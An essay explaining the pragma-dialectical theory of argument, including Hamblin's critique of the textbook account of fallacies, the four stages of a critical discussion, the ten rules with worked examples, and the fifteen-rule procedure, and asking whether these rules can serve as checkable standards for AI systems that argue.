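# Pragma-dialectical rules for critical discussion as standards for AI argument

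## What a critical discussion is

Pragma-dialectics is a theory of argumentation that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began to develop at the University of Amsterdam in the 1970s. Its central concept is the critical discussion, an ideal exchange in which two parties test a claim by argument under fixed rules. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst count any breach of those rules as a fallacy. They designed the rules for people, but the rules could also serve as a standard for AI systems that argue. Such a standard would be most useful in philosophy, because philosophers have no agreed set of right answers against which to grade an AI system.

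In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a program called Lean verified every step. No program does the same for an argument about free will or personal identity, because philosophers rarely agree on axioms, their key terms shift in meaning, and much of the argument usually lies in unstated premises. Still, a checker that cannot judge the conclusion might be able to judge how each side argued, such as whether it defended its own claims or attacked what the other side had actually said.

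Rules of conduct help only if checkers can apply them reliably. A norm is checkable if independent checkers, following a stated procedure, can decide from the transcript whether someone has broken it and reach the same verdict. "Be charitable" does not meet this standard as it stands, because two fair-minded readers will often disagree about what charity required. "Answer the question before you ask another" comes much closer to meeting it.

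### Hamblin's complaint about the textbooks

The idea that a fallacy is a kind of misconduct, and not just an error in logic, grew out of criticism of logic textbooks. Mid-century textbooks tended to give fallacies a short chapter with a list of names and a stock example of each. Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic* (1961) listed eighteen informal fallacies. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher and computer scientist Charles Hamblin called this "the standard treatment" and thought it about as debased and dogmatic as a treatment could be. His best-known objection was to its definition of a fallacy, which he reconstructed as an argument that "seems to be valid but is not so". An argument is valid, in the technical sense used here, if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false.

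Begging the question does not fit, because an argument that begs the question can be valid. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately gave the example of someone who argues that unlimited freedom of speech must benefit the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone should be perfectly free to express their sentiments. The premise restates the conclusion, so if the premise is true, the conclusion must be true too. The argument is therefore valid, but it gives someone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it.

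The fallacy of many questions consists of asking a question, not making an argument. If someone must answer yes or no to "Are you still a member of the Ku Klux Klan?", either answer concedes past membership. The question is faulty, but it can't be invalid because it has no premises or conclusion.

The word "seems" is also a problem, because an argument may seem valid to one reader but not to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry adds that the definition is too broad, because many good arguments from evidence are not deductively valid and would count as fallacies if they seemed valid. The same entry notes that the definition was never as widespread as Hamblin suggested. Copi, for example, wrote "correct" rather than "valid".

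Hamblin's remedy was to examine arguments within the dialogue around them rather than in isolation. *A Critical Discussion Game for Prohibiting Fallacies* (Visser, Budzynska and Reed, 2017) gives an example of why this helps. Bob says that Dundee is a very interesting city. Alice asks why. Bob replies that Dundee has some interest because it is close to the Scottish Highlands. Taken alone, that reply is a decent argument. But Bob has replaced his original claim with a weaker one, and a reader can see this only by comparing both of his turns.

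Mackenzie, who joined Hamblin's seminar in 1968, argues in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011) that Hamblin's real aim was to understand logic through dialogue, and that fallacies were a convenient way to approach it. Hamblin built dialogue games, which are formal protocols that fix which moves each party may make and what each move commits that party to. In the simplest case, if one party asks "Is it the case that p?", the other party must move next and reply "p", "It is not the case that p" or "I'm not sure that p". Anyone with the transcript can check whether the parties followed this norm, though the check is easy because the language is formal and permits only three replies.

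### What van Eemeren and Grootendorst borrowed

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst followed Hamblin towards dialogue. Some philosophers continued to treat fallacies as failures to justify a belief, and some psychologists now treat them as arguments that score badly on a probability calculation. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst came from outside logic, van Eemeren from linguistics and Grootendorst from speech communication. They started studying argumentation together in the early 1970s, as van Eemeren recalled in *Argumentation Theory and Argumentative Practices* (2017). He has written that both disciplines felt narrow to them, and that they wanted to encourage people to take a reasoned part in the arguments that matter to an open and democratic society.

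Van Eemeren and Grootendorst took from Karl Popper's critical rationalism the idea that no claim is beyond criticism, so the reasonable thing to do with a claim is to test whether it survives. Popper also influenced the theory through Hamblin, who had been his pupil. They applied the idea to value judgements and practical proposals as well as factual statements, which is part of why the theory can be applied to ethics. It also explains why they did not treat lasting consensus as the goal, but expected people to resolve one difference and move on to the next. Van Eemeren calls a continual flux of opinions indispensable for intellectual, social and cultural progress.

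The "pragma" in the name comes from pragmatics, the study of language in use, and especially from speech act theory, which J. L. Austin and John Searle developed. On their account, saying something is also doing something, such as promising, asking or asserting, and the act creates obligations for the speaker. The logician Erik Krabbe gives an example in which someone asks which vegetable you would like, you say endive, and they announce that they don't care and serve you rutabaga. They haven't lied, but they have acted improperly, because asking the question committed them to taking some interest in the answer.

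"Dialectics" refers to formal dialectic, the systems developed by Hamblin, by Paul Lorenzen's school at Erlangen, and by Else Barth and her co-authors. In a 1977 paper on personal attacks, Barth and Martens had already analysed fallacies as failures to meet the conditions of rational dialogue. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst applied this idea to ordinary speech, and to whole discussions rather than only the inferences in them.

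In pragma-dialectics, a fallacy is any move by either party, at any point in the discussion, that breaks a rule of critical discussion. This definition drops all the conditions in Hamblin's version of the textbook definition. A fallacy need not be an argument, so it need not be an invalid one, and it need not deceive anyone. For example, a threat that silences the other party is a fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry remarks that this makes the theory more like a moral code than a set of logical principles. That seems right, and it is not a great drawback for a standard of conduct.

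### The four stages

Van Eemeren and Garssen describe in *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice* how they teach students the model of a critical discussion. One of their examples, a dispute about disposable cups, goes through all four stages once a few details are added.

In the *confrontation stage*, the parties make their difference of opinion explicit. Ruth says that the office should replace its Styrofoam cups with paper ones. Owen says he isn't convinced. Ruth's claim is now a standpoint, something Owen can ask her to defend.

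In the *opening stage* the parties establish who will defend what, and what they can both take for granted. Ruth is the protagonist, who defends the standpoint, and Owen is the antagonist, who doubts or criticises it. Both accept that the office will go on using disposable cups of some kind, and that harm to the environment counts against a cup. These are starting points, as are any procedures they accept, such as dealing with one objection at a time. Without at least one shared starting point, Ruth would have nothing to argue from. People in a real office leave most of this unsaid, and van Eemeren and Garssen tell their students to work out the starting points even when the stage is implicit.

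The *argumentation stage* is what most people would call the argument. Ruth says that paper cups would be better for the environment and, when Owen asks why, adds that they are biodegradable. Owen then asks whether they really break down in the landfill where the office's rubbish goes. Ruth now has to answer him or find another argument. The effect of his question depends on how her case is structured. Her point about biodegradability supports her point about the environment, so if it fails, that line of defence fails too, unless she can repair it. If she had also argued, separately, that paper cups were cheaper, her standpoint could survive the loss.

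In the *concluding stage* they establish the result. Owen gives up his doubt if Ruth has met the criticism, and Ruth gives up the standpoint if she has not. Van Eemeren and Garssen count the difference as resolved only if one of these happens. If Owen got bored, or the manager ordered paper cups and sent everyone back to work, the quarrel would end without being resolved. Ruth's failure would not show that Styrofoam should stay, because, as Visser and colleagues point out, no longer accepting a standpoint is different from accepting its opposite.

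So far, Owen has only expressed doubt. Pragma-dialecticians call this a non-mixed difference of opinion, in which only one party has a standpoint to defend. If Owen had said, "No, we should keep the Styrofoam," the difference would be mixed, with two opposed standpoints. Each party would be the protagonist of its own standpoint and the antagonist of the other's, and Owen would also have a burden of proof, the duty to defend his standpoint when asked.

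Philosophers often confuse doubting a claim with denying it. A reader who finds an argument for free will unconvincing is not thereby a determinist and does not have to defend determinism. A checker has to decide whether someone is doubting a claim or denying it before it can judge that anyone is evading the burden of proof. The wording alone does not always make this clear, since "I'm not sure that's right" can express honest doubt or polite disagreement.

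### An ideal, and how real talk compares with it

The critical discussion is a benchmark that hardly any real conversation matches, and van Eemeren and Grootendorst never claimed otherwise. In the late 1970s they presented it to lawyers, policy-makers and academics, who asked what they could learn from it about how people argue in their own fields. Van Eemeren admits that he and Grootendorst "had not the faintest idea" what was distinctive about those fields.

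Part of their eventual answer was a method of reconstruction. Before judging a piece of real argument, the analyst deletes what is irrelevant to the difference of opinion, adds what the parties left implicit, rearranges elements that are out of order, and gives a single wording to elements that amount to the same thing. The method can be applied to essays as well as conversations, because an essay's author is arguing with a reader who might have doubts, even if that reader never replies. Reconstruction makes the model usable, but it also makes the analyst's conclusions harder to check. Each of the four operations takes judgement, so two analysts who agree completely about the rules may reconstruct a text differently and then disagree about whether it contains a fallacy.

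Breaking a rule counts as a fallacy only if one can treat the exchange as an attempt to resolve a difference of opinion. People who are joking or haggling may break every rule without committing a fallacy in this sense.

### Answering for what one says

Van Eemeren and Garssen teach students to attend to the roles the parties have publicly taken on and to leave out personal feelings and interests, such as whether Owen loathes Ruth or Ruth owns shares in a paper mill. Under this principle, which they call *externalization*, the obligations that arise in a discussion are public commitments that come with speech acts. A party can be held to these commitments because of what it has said, whatever it privately believes.

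A party is committed to more than the sentences it has uttered. Mackenzie gives the example of someone who has agreed that every human is mortal and that Socrates is human. That person may not deny that Socrates is mortal, and must agree to it if asked, unless they take back one of the premises. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing what the speaker believes about Socrates.

Commitments can also come from what a speaker leaves out. Van Eemeren and Garssen imagine a critic who says that John Irving's newest book isn't much, because it is not about real life. The argument seems to rely on an unexpressed premise, something like "good books are about real life". At a minimum, the critic is committed to "if this book is not about real life, it isn't much", but Van Eemeren and Garssen think the analyst should usually go further and attribute the general rule. So externalization does not make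 every commitment explicit, though the evidence for each is still public.

Hamblin preferred the word "accepted" to "believed", so a referee can judge an argument without knowing what the arguer believes. Walton and Johnson contrast his approach with the belief-desire-intention model, in which a rational agent updates its beliefs and uses them to justify a claim. A referee using that model would need to know those beliefs. Mackenzie suggests that Hamblin's understanding of computers may have contributed to his preference, and notes that his focus on public linguistic acts made his work directly applicable to exchanges between people and computers, and among computers.

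Mackenzie wrote that in 2011, and the point matters more now that language models can argue at length about almost any topic. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model has beliefs at all. If it does, there is no settled way to read them from its internal workings, and asking it only produces more text. Externalization lets a referee leave these questions open. Suppose a model asserts that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and a few turns later, without withdrawing that claim, argues from the premise that they do. The transcript shows the conflict, so the model has to give up one of the two claims, and nobody needs to find out which one it believes.

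The principle gives a referee no way to deal with a party that makes its commitments insincerely. *Belief, Rationality And The "Jurisdiction Of Argumentation"* (2010) reports David Godden's related complaint that accounts built on commitment, including Hamblin's and pragma-dialectics, pay too little attention to the ordinary thought that arguments ought to affect what people believe. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst do, however, attach "higher-order conditions" to the model, which concern the parties' attitudes and the circumstances they argue in. Holding people to the rules makes sense only where these conditions are met. Because a transcript is poor evidence about attitudes, van Eemeren and Garssen have the analyst treat an exchange as a critical discussion unless it is clear that the conditions fail.

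## The ten rules and the case for them

Ten rules apply to what the parties say in a critical discussion. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst began with seventeen rules in 1984 and later reduced them to ten prohibitions, often called the Ten Commandments. A more technical procedure, with fifteen rules, suits programmers better. The rule names and order below come from van Eemeren and Garssen's *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (2023), and the matching fallacies come mostly from van Eemeren's *Argumentation Theory* (2018).

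| Rule | What it requires | Traditional fallacies it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Neither party may stop the other from putting forward a standpoint or doubting one. | Personal attack (*ad hominem*), threat (*ad baculum*), appeal to pity (*ad misericordiam*) |
| 2. Obligation to Defend | Whoever puts forward a standpoint must defend it when asked. | Shifting the burden of proof, one kind of appeal to authority (*ad verecundiam*) |
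| 3. Standpoint | An attack must address the standpoint that the other party actually put forward. | Straw man |
| 4. Relevance | A defence must consist of argument, and the argument must bear on the standpoint. | Irrelevant argument (*ignoratio elenchi*), playing on the audience's feelings |
| 5. Unexpressed Premise | Speakers answer for the premises they leave unstated, and critics may not invent others for them. | No well-known name, though close to the straw man |
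| 6. Starting Point | Neither party may falsely treat something as agreed, or deny what they did agree. | Begging the question, many questions |
| 7. Validity | Reasoning that a speaker has spelled out in full must be logically valid. | Denying the antecedent, affirming the consequent, composition, division |
| 8. Argument Scheme | Any other reasoning must use a suitable argument scheme correctly before it counts as a conclusive defence. | Hasty generalisation, false analogy, slippery slope |
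| 9. Concluding | The protagonist may not keep a standpoint after an inconclusive defence, and the antagonist may not keep doubting after a conclusive one. | Appeal to ignorance (*ad ignorantiam*) |
| 10. Language Use | Both parties must speak clearly enough and may not twist each other's words. | Ambiguity |

Suppose Ruth and Owen, who argued earlier about disposable cups, go to lunch, and Ruth says that eating meat is wrong. Owen isn't convinced, but he doesn't claim that eating meat is all right either, so at first only Ruth has a standpoint to defend.

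### The freedom to object

When Ruth tells Owen, "You grew up on a pig farm, so you don't get an opinion on this," she breaks the Freedom Rule with a personal attack that casts suspicion on his motives. Other personal attacks call the opponent stupid or dishonest, or point out that his actions don't match his words. Owen still has his doubt but has stopped voicing it, and they can't resolve a difference of opinion that one of them can't state.

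A threat or a plea for pity can silence Owen just as well. People can also limit the subject by declaring a standpoint taboo, which stops others from putting it forward, or sacrosanct, which stops others from doubting it. Philosophers need this part of the rule more than most people do, since some of them defend unwelcome claims, such as that it is better never to have been born. The technical version of the rule sets no conditions on a standpoint's content or on the credentials of the person who puts it forward.

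That breadth is awkward for AI systems, because a developer who trains a chatbot to refuse certain topics has in effect declared some standpoints taboo. One could reply that the chatbot has merely declined to enter the discussion, which breaks no rule, but this is less convincing if the chatbot refuses halfway through.

The rule permits some personal attacks that good manners would forbid. Van Eemeren and Garssen point out that a politician may properly call another politician unreliable, and that anyone may attack the credentials of a speaker who wrongly poses as an expert, since that speaker has made the credentials part of the argument. A checker that flagged every insult would therefore make many mistakes. The checker has to determine whether the remark answered something the other party had said or simply shut that party out.

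### Who has to prove what

Ruth shifts the burden of proof when she says, "Why should I prove it? You prove there's nothing wrong with it." She made the claim and Owen only doubted it, so if she won't defend it, they have nothing to test. She could also evade the burden without passing it to Owen, by calling her claim obvious or by wording it so that nothing could count against it. *Argumentation Theory* gives the example "Real men are leaders". If someone points to a man who leads nobody, the speaker can say he isn't a real man.

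*Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2001) treats the burden of proof as a way of dividing up the work of a discussion, not as a moral duty or a judgement about which claim is likelier. Ruth has to answer the objections Owen raises, but not every possible objection. If he questions one of her reasons, she has to defend that too. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser disagree with the philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Douglas Walton, who held that a decent first argument moves the burden to the other side. After Ruth's first argument it is Owen's turn, but he may simply ask another question.

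Questions carry no burden of proof, however serious they are. This seems hard on Ruth, because she has discharged her burden only when Owen finds her answers thorough enough, and a stubborn Owen could keep questioning her forever. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser count it as a fallacy to keep repeating questions that the protagonist has already answered satisfactorily, but someone other than Owen should decide which answers were satisfactory. A checker can easily spot a repeated question, though it is harder to judge whether the first answer was good enough. Jan Albert van Laar has examined what a mere doubter owes in return, and makes those duties depend on how the other side reacts to the doubt, just as a proponent's duties do.

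Ruth doesn't have to defend her claim if she has already defended it successfully against Owen from the same starting points, or if the two of them can't agree on any starting points. The second exemption could matter in philosophy, where one party may treat moral intuitions as evidence and the other may give them no weight.

Now suppose Owen says, "No, eating meat is perfectly fine." The difference is now mixed, so each of them has a standpoint to defend, and they must decide who goes first. Whately favoured existing beliefs and institutions, so whoever wanted to challenge them had to argue first. *The allocation of the burden of proof in mixed disputes* finds this inadequate for everyday disputes with no presumption in favour of a status quo. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst proposed that, in fairness, the party with the easier claim to defend should start, but that works only if both parties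 agree to it.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002), in *A Pragmatic View Of The Burden Of Proof*, later proposed deciding who should argue first by what the two speakers had taken for granted before the dispute. In one example, someone accuses another person of dropping a vase and, when that person denies it, demands proof of innocence. The demand is out of order because the accusation upset what the two had assumed about each other, so the accuser should argue first. In the other example, someone mentions that a train leaves at ten, and the listener objects. Here the listener should argue first, because an ordinary piece of information upset nothing until the listener challenged it. The proposal also prevents endless rounds of "you first". If Ruth asks Owen to begin and he asks her instead, she must either begin or open a discussion about the order.

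A philosophical sceptic who only asks how anyone knows about the external world has nothing to defend. A sceptic who asserts that nobody knows about it must defend that claim, just as an opponent who claims to know plenty must defend theirs. But the two may share no status quo that settles who should argue first, so a transcript will often show what each has to defend without showing who should have begun.

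### Keeping to the point

Owen tells Ruth, "So you think a mosquito matters as much as a child," though she never said that. This is a straw man, which breaks the Standpoint Rule. Refuting the claim about mosquitoes would not resolve their disagreement about meat. Owen could do the same harm by leaving out Ruth's qualifications or attributing other vegetarians' views to her.

The Standpoint Rule covers only attacks, so it doesn't apply when a protagonist distorts their own standpoint, as Bob did when he retreated from saying Dundee was "very interesting" to saying it had "some interest". *Argumentation Theory* acknowledges that this also prevents the disagreement from being resolved. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser treat weakening a standpoint in this way as a fallacious way of handling the burden of proof, which would put Bob's retreat under the Obligation to Defend Rule.

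The Relevance Rule requires a party to defend a standpoint with arguments for that standpoint. Ruth breaks it if all she says is "Just think of the lambs in spring", because that plays on Owen's feelings. She also breaks it if she says "Meat has become terribly expensive", which is an argument for buying less meat but not for its being wrong. If Owen gave in to either remark, he would drop his doubt without a relevant reason. A speaker may combine emotion or a display of good character with argument but may not replace argument with them, so a harrowing description of a slaughterhouse is allowed if it supports a premise about suffering.

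In *The relevance problem in the analysis of argumentative texts*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst call one part of a text relevant to another if the relation between them serves a certain goal. In a critical discussion, that goal is to resolve the difference of opinion. They complain that scholars had been studying two separate matters under the name of relevance. Linguists asked how a remark connects to what came before. In one of their examples, a student agonises over whether to major in accounting or anthropology and mentions Jim, who chose anthropology and now earns nothing. The friend replies that he ran into Jim and they decided to play racquetball. Logicians asked whether a remark clearly meant as a reason is a good one. In their example, a woman dismissed a report accusing oil companies of conspiring over petrol prices because her husband had worked for an oil company for thirty years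 and it had always been good to him. She clearly meant this as a reason to reject the report, but it has no bearing on petrol prices.

The Relevance Rule concerns the quality of reasons, but a checker can't judge a reason before working out how it connects to the rest of the discussion. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst give the example of a mover and his assistant who have carried a piano to the first floor and must take it to the second. The assistant says they'll never manage it and suggests a cigarette. The mover asks whether they must move it any further, or whether his assistant would rather leave it there. He knows the answer to both questions, so taken literally they are pointless. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst reconstruct the first as a standpoint, that the piano must go up, and the second as an argument for it, that they can't leave it where it is. A checker that took the questions literally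 would mark a good argument as irrelevant. But a checker that interprets too generously can find a point in anything, and van Eemeren and Grootendorst insist that the analyst show why a particular reconstruction is right.

Relevance also depends on the stage of the discussion. Asking "What do you mean by 'wrong'?" can help clarify a term before the argument starts, but the question is not a reason for any claim. A verdict of "irrelevant" is useful only with an explanation of which part of the remark fails and what that part should have done.

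### What the parties leave unsaid or take as agreed

Ruth argues that eating meat is wrong because it makes animals suffer. Owen replies, "So anything that causes suffering is wrong." He has broken the Unexpressed Premise Rule. Ruth's argument needs a premise that links suffering to wrongness, but a fair reading would supply a milder one, such as that it is wrong to cause serious suffering without a good reason. Van Eemeren calls the premise that the context supports the *pragmatic optimum*, and a critic who goes beyond it distorts the argument. Ruth would break the same rule if she relied on the link and then said, "I never said suffering mattered." In both cases, they stop testing the argument she gave.

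An older code placed stricter limits on critics. ICAR's *Rules*, a reference entry on systems of rules for argument, reproduces the seven rules of "honorable controversy" that the logician Levi Hedge published in 1838. One rule forbids charging an opponent with the consequences of a doctrine unless the opponent has expressly avowed them. This rule is much easier to check than the pragmatic optimum, but it would let people escape responsibility for almost everything they imply.

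The Starting Point Rule deals with what the parties have accepted. "When did you stop caring about animals?" breaks it by treating as agreed something that Owen would deny. So does "It's wrong because it's immoral", which restates the disputed claim as if he had already accepted it. One of the theory's better results is that it treats Hamblin's two awkward cases, begging the question and many questions, as the same mistake, even though the first can be a valid argument and the second isn't an argument at all.

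Owen can break the rule as well. If he has granted that animals feel pain and denies it once Ruth relies on it, he takes away a premise her argument depends on. Starting points need not be true. The parties hold them fixed for one discussion and may dispute them in another.

### Testing the reasoning

Ruth makes an exception for oysters. "If an animal can suffer, it's wrong to eat it. Oysters can't suffer. So it's not wrong to eat oysters." This argument is invalid, because eating oysters could be wrong for some other reason. If Owen accepted it, he would accept a conclusion that the premises don't support. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent, and it breaks the Validity Rule.

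That rule applies only when the speaker has spelled out the whole argument, since an argument with a missing premise is usually invalid as it stands. An earlier version, from 1996, which *The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) quotes, required arguments to be valid or to become valid once someone stated their unexpressed premises. Read literally, this excludes very little, because any argument becomes valid if you add "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". The present version applies to fewer arguments but can rule some of them out.

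The Argument Scheme Rule covers everything else, which is most real argument. An argument scheme is a common pattern of reasoning with critical questions that test its use. *Argumentation Theory* sorts schemes into three families, according to whether the reason is a sign of what the standpoint says, resembles it, or causes it. Someone who argues that cameras will work in the Amsterdam metro because they work in the London underground has to address whether the two systems are comparable. If Owen says, "Give up beef and next they'll jail us for swatting flies", he has to address whether giving up beef would lead to that. Without a good answer, his argument is a slippery slope, and the difference of opinion remains unresolved because he hasn't shown that his reason supports his claim.

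A speaker can also use an argument scheme where it doesn't belong. "We must have free will, because otherwise nobody would deserve punishment, and that would be dreadful" defends a factual claim on the grounds that its falsehood would be unwelcome. Van Eemeren and Garssen compare this with a legitimate form of argument, which rejects a claim because it implies something false. The fallacy replaces "false" with "undesirable", and a vague phrase can hide the change. Philosophers often reject a view because it has "unacceptable consequences", so a checker could ask whether they mean false or undesirable ones. In ethics the answer will not always settle whether the argument is fallacious, because someone may treat a moral theory's awful consequences as evidence that the theory is false.

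### Finishing, and being clear

Owen breaks the Concluding Rule when he says, "You haven't proved it's wrong, so it's fine." He has turned his doubt into the opposite claim without defending it, as if everyone had to hold one view or the other. Ruth would make a similar mistake if she answered his last objection and then declared it an established fact that eating meat is wrong. A successful defence shows only that her standpoint holds up given what she and Owen both accepted, and another antagonist might not accept the same things. The rule also doesn't allow either of them to refuse to yield. Their difference of opinion isn't resolved until they agree on whether the defence succeeded.

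"People have a right to eat what they like, so eating meat is right" breaks the Language Use Rule, because "right" changes its meaning halfway. If Owen accepted this, their agreement would rest on an ambiguity. Unclear language can also make people argue when they don't disagree. Van Eemeren accepts that nobody can be perfectly clear, so the rule requires only sufficient clarity.

The second half of this rule forbids the parties to "deliberately" misinterpret each other. But a transcript rarely shows whether a misreading was deliberate, and under the rest of the theory, the checker should ignore private intentions. The 1996 version avoided this problem by requiring each party to interpret the other as carefully and accurately as possible. That is no easier to check than "Be charitable", so neither wording gives a checkable norm.

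### One appeal to authority, three fallacies

Van Eemeren and Garssen divide the bad appeal to authority, which textbooks usually treat as a single fallacy, into three. A speaker who says "You can take it from me that every war leads to another war" gives a personal guarantee instead of defending the claim, which breaks the Obligation to Defend Rule. A speaker who tries to defend the claim but cites only his own good qualities breaks the Relevance Rule. A speaker who cites an authority from the wrong field breaks the Argument Scheme Rule. *Argumentation Theory* gives the example of someone who supports the same claim about war by quoting the eminent theologian Hans Küng. Citing a real expert on the subject can be sound.

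The split is useful to a checker because each fallacy needs a different test. A checker can usually spot a bare guarantee or a display of credentials in the transcript. To judge the Küng case, the checker needs outside knowledge of who is an expert in what, and in parts of philosophy people dispute whether there are experts in the relevant sense. A physicist can rely on a colleague's measurement, but it is less clear what anyone gains by relying on Kant's word that lying is wrong.

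Appeals to popularity can likewise break two different rules. Stirring up the audience's feelings breaks the Relevance Rule, while arguing that a claim is true because most people believe it can break the Argument Scheme Rule. The theory groups this second argument with the appeal to Küng, because both treat someone's acceptance of a claim as a sign that it is true.

Sorting fallacies by rule also brought to light some obstacles that had no name. Van Eemeren and Garssen list seven:

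- declaring a standpoint sacrosanct
- evading the burden of proof by immunising a standpoint against criticism
- denying an unexpressed premise
- falsely presenting something as a common starting point
- falsely presenting a premise as self-evident
- denying an accepted starting point
- treating a successful defence as proof that the standpoint is true

Four of these are about what the parties had agreed or left unsaid, which a textbook that covers arguments one at a time could easily omit.

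### Do the rules do their job?

In *Argumentation Theory*, van Eemeren supposes that each rule is necessary for a reasonable discussion and that together they are sufficient. He says rules have problem-validity if they are effective at resolving differences of opinion on the merits, and he gives two arguments that the ten rules have it.

One argument for the rules considers each rule in turn and shows what goes wrong without it, as in Ruth and Owen's lunch. The argument is persuasive, but it shows only that each rule removes an obstacle to settling the question, not that the rule is necessary. People sometimes insult each other and settle the question anyway, and van Eemeren grants that a discussion can recover from a fallacy.

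The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "on the merits". If the goal were only to end a disagreement, threats would work very well, and so would an invalid argument that happened to convince both sides. They count as obstacles only because they end the disagreement without properly testing the standpoint. Someone who wants such a test, rather than just an end to the disagreement, has good reason to accept most of the rules. Epistemologists have attacked the theory on the further question of whether passing the test gives anyone a reason to *believe* the standpoint.

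In his other argument, van Eemeren checks the rules against the traditional fallacies. He regards the power to exclude them as the ultimate test of problem-validity, and the rules do cover the best-known ones. The test is only partly independent of the rules, because if a fallacy is defined as a breach of a rule, the rules exclude every fallacy automatically. The comparison means something only because the traditional list came first, and Hamblin found that tradition debased. Where textbooks define a fallacy in several ways, van Eemeren picks its most disruptive feature, which makes a good fit more likely. Passing the test still counts for something, since rules that allowed straw men would be defective. But it cannot show that the ten rules are sufficient, because, as van Eemeren says, new fallacies may turn up at any time.

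### Where the rules get their authority

Ruth might ask why she should follow any of these rules. *The Rabbit In The Hat* begins its answer by comparing them with the eleven rules for argument in James Johnson's *Logic and Rhetoric* (1962). Johnson's rules were mostly advice, such as staying cool and looking up established facts instead of arguing about them. He said people should admit mistakes because nobody loses face by doing so. *The Rabbit In The Hat* replies that people do lose face, which is why they dislike admitting mistakes. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst wrote their rules as obligations and prohibitions, which need a better foundation than friendly advice does.

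According to the Münchhausen trilemma, which the philosopher Hans Albert discussed, any attempt to justify a claim completely will go on forever, run in a circle, or stop at an arbitrary point. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst accepted this and turned instead to Popper's idea of testing claims. But the rules regulate that testing. *The Rabbit In The Hat* suggests that much of the explanation for the rules is therefore circular, since the idea of a critical discussion tells us which rules we need and the rules tell us what a critical discussion is. This isn't absurd, because the rules of chess also define chess, but defining critical discussion doesn't give anyone a reason to take part in one, just as the rules of chess don't give anyone a reason to play.

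Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call their approach a pragmatic way out of the trilemma, because a chain of argument may stop at a point that the other party accepts. The parties agree on their rules, like their other starting points, in the opening stage. Rules need both problem-validity and conventional validity, which means that the people arguing accept them. Van Eemeren and Garssen hold that it is pointless to ask whether people accept a rule before establishing that it works. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst argued that the rules should in principle be acceptable to anyone whose main aim is to settle a dispute, because the rules were designed for that purpose. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary people do accept them.

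*The Rabbit In The Hat* tries to reduce the number of rules that need an outside defence by pairing rights with duties. The Freedom Rule gives Ruth the right to put forward standpoints, which brings a duty to defend them. It also gives Owen the right to doubt them, which brings a duty to attack only what she actually said. Since his criticism must keep to the point, he can expect her defence to do so too. The Obligation to Defend, Standpoint and Relevance Rules therefore follow from the Freedom Rule. The other five follow from the Concluding Rule. If Owen must withdraw his doubt when Ruth argues well, he may insist that her argument be valid, clear and of a suitable kind, that its hidden premises be open to inspection, and that it start from premises he accepts. Only the Freedom and Concluding Rules still need an outside defence, which the paper does not give.

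The right to put forward standpoints is only loosely connected to the duty to defend them. In one of the paper's own examples of a right that brings a duty, a citizen who may vote must not prevent others from voting. By the same reasoning, Ruth's right to put forward standpoints would bring a duty to let Owen put forward his, which the Freedom Rule already requires. A duty to *defend* her standpoints needs some further reason, and the obvious one is that nobody could test them otherwise, which repeats the argument from problem-validity.

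Whether Ruth can reasonably reject the rules depends partly on whether she wants to resolve the difference by argument. If she doesn't, nothing in the theory shows that she ought to, and at lunch she may well be right to talk about something else. If she does but thinks one of the rules gets in the way, she can say so, because van Eemeren and Garssen allow anyone to question a rule's problem-validity at any time and to replace the rule with a better one. She might argue, for instance, that a duty to answer every critical question makes discussions endless. It would be odd for her to argue that nobody ever has to defend a standpoint, since she would be defending one as she spoke. But that shows only that the Obligation to Defend Rule is hard to argue against, and she could still break it by keeping quiet.

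People seldom agree to the rules explicitly. Van Eemeren and Garssen observe that the parties to a lawsuit accept its procedures by taking part, and that friends rely on what they learned at home and at school. They also regard rules imposed by an institution as similar in practice to rules the parties have agreed on. AI systems that argue with each other would be in much the same position as the parties to a lawsuit, because whoever sets up the exchange can make the rules a condition of taking part. The organiser would still need a reason to choose these rules over others, and the best one available is the argument from problem-validity.

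## The rules as a computer program

The Concluding Rule requires Owen to give up his doubt once Ruth has defended her standpoint conclusively, but none of the ten rules defines a conclusive defence. People can work that out as they argue, but a programmer needs a definition. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst gave one in their 2004 book, as part of a longer procedure of fifteen rules. The ten rules simplify that procedure. *Reasonableness in context* (2014) describes them as derived from it, and Visser and colleagues, who turned part of the longer procedure into a working program, call the ten rules practical rules of thumb.

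### The fifteen-rule procedure

The program's example is the standpoint "Britain should disarm", which here means giving up nuclear weapons. Suppose Ruth puts it forward and Owen doubts it. *A dialogue game for critical discussion* (Visser, 2016) goes through the fifteen rules in order. After the first five, Ruth and Owen can start arguing.

Rule 1 gives Ruth and Owen an unconditional right to put forward or doubt any standpoint. Rule 2 lets Owen challenge Ruth to defend hers, and Rule 3 obliges her to accept the challenge unless he refuses to share any premises or rules with her. That obligation lasts until she successfully defends the standpoint or retracts it. Rule 4 fixes their roles for the rest of the discussion. Ruth will normally be the protagonist because the standpoint is hers, though they may agree otherwise. Rule 5 requires them to settle in advance how she may defend the standpoint,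 how he may attack it, and what will count as success. Neither may question these arrangements once the discussion has started. If Ruth comes to think one of them is unfair, she has to raise it in a separate discussion about the rules.

Under Rule 6, Ruth may defend her standpoint only by giving arguments for it. Owen may attack it only by doubting what an argument asserts or by doubting that the argument supports the standpoint. Each kind of doubt has its own test. These tests are the main benefit of the longer procedure for a programmer, because under the ten rules Owen largely decided for himself when he was satisfied.

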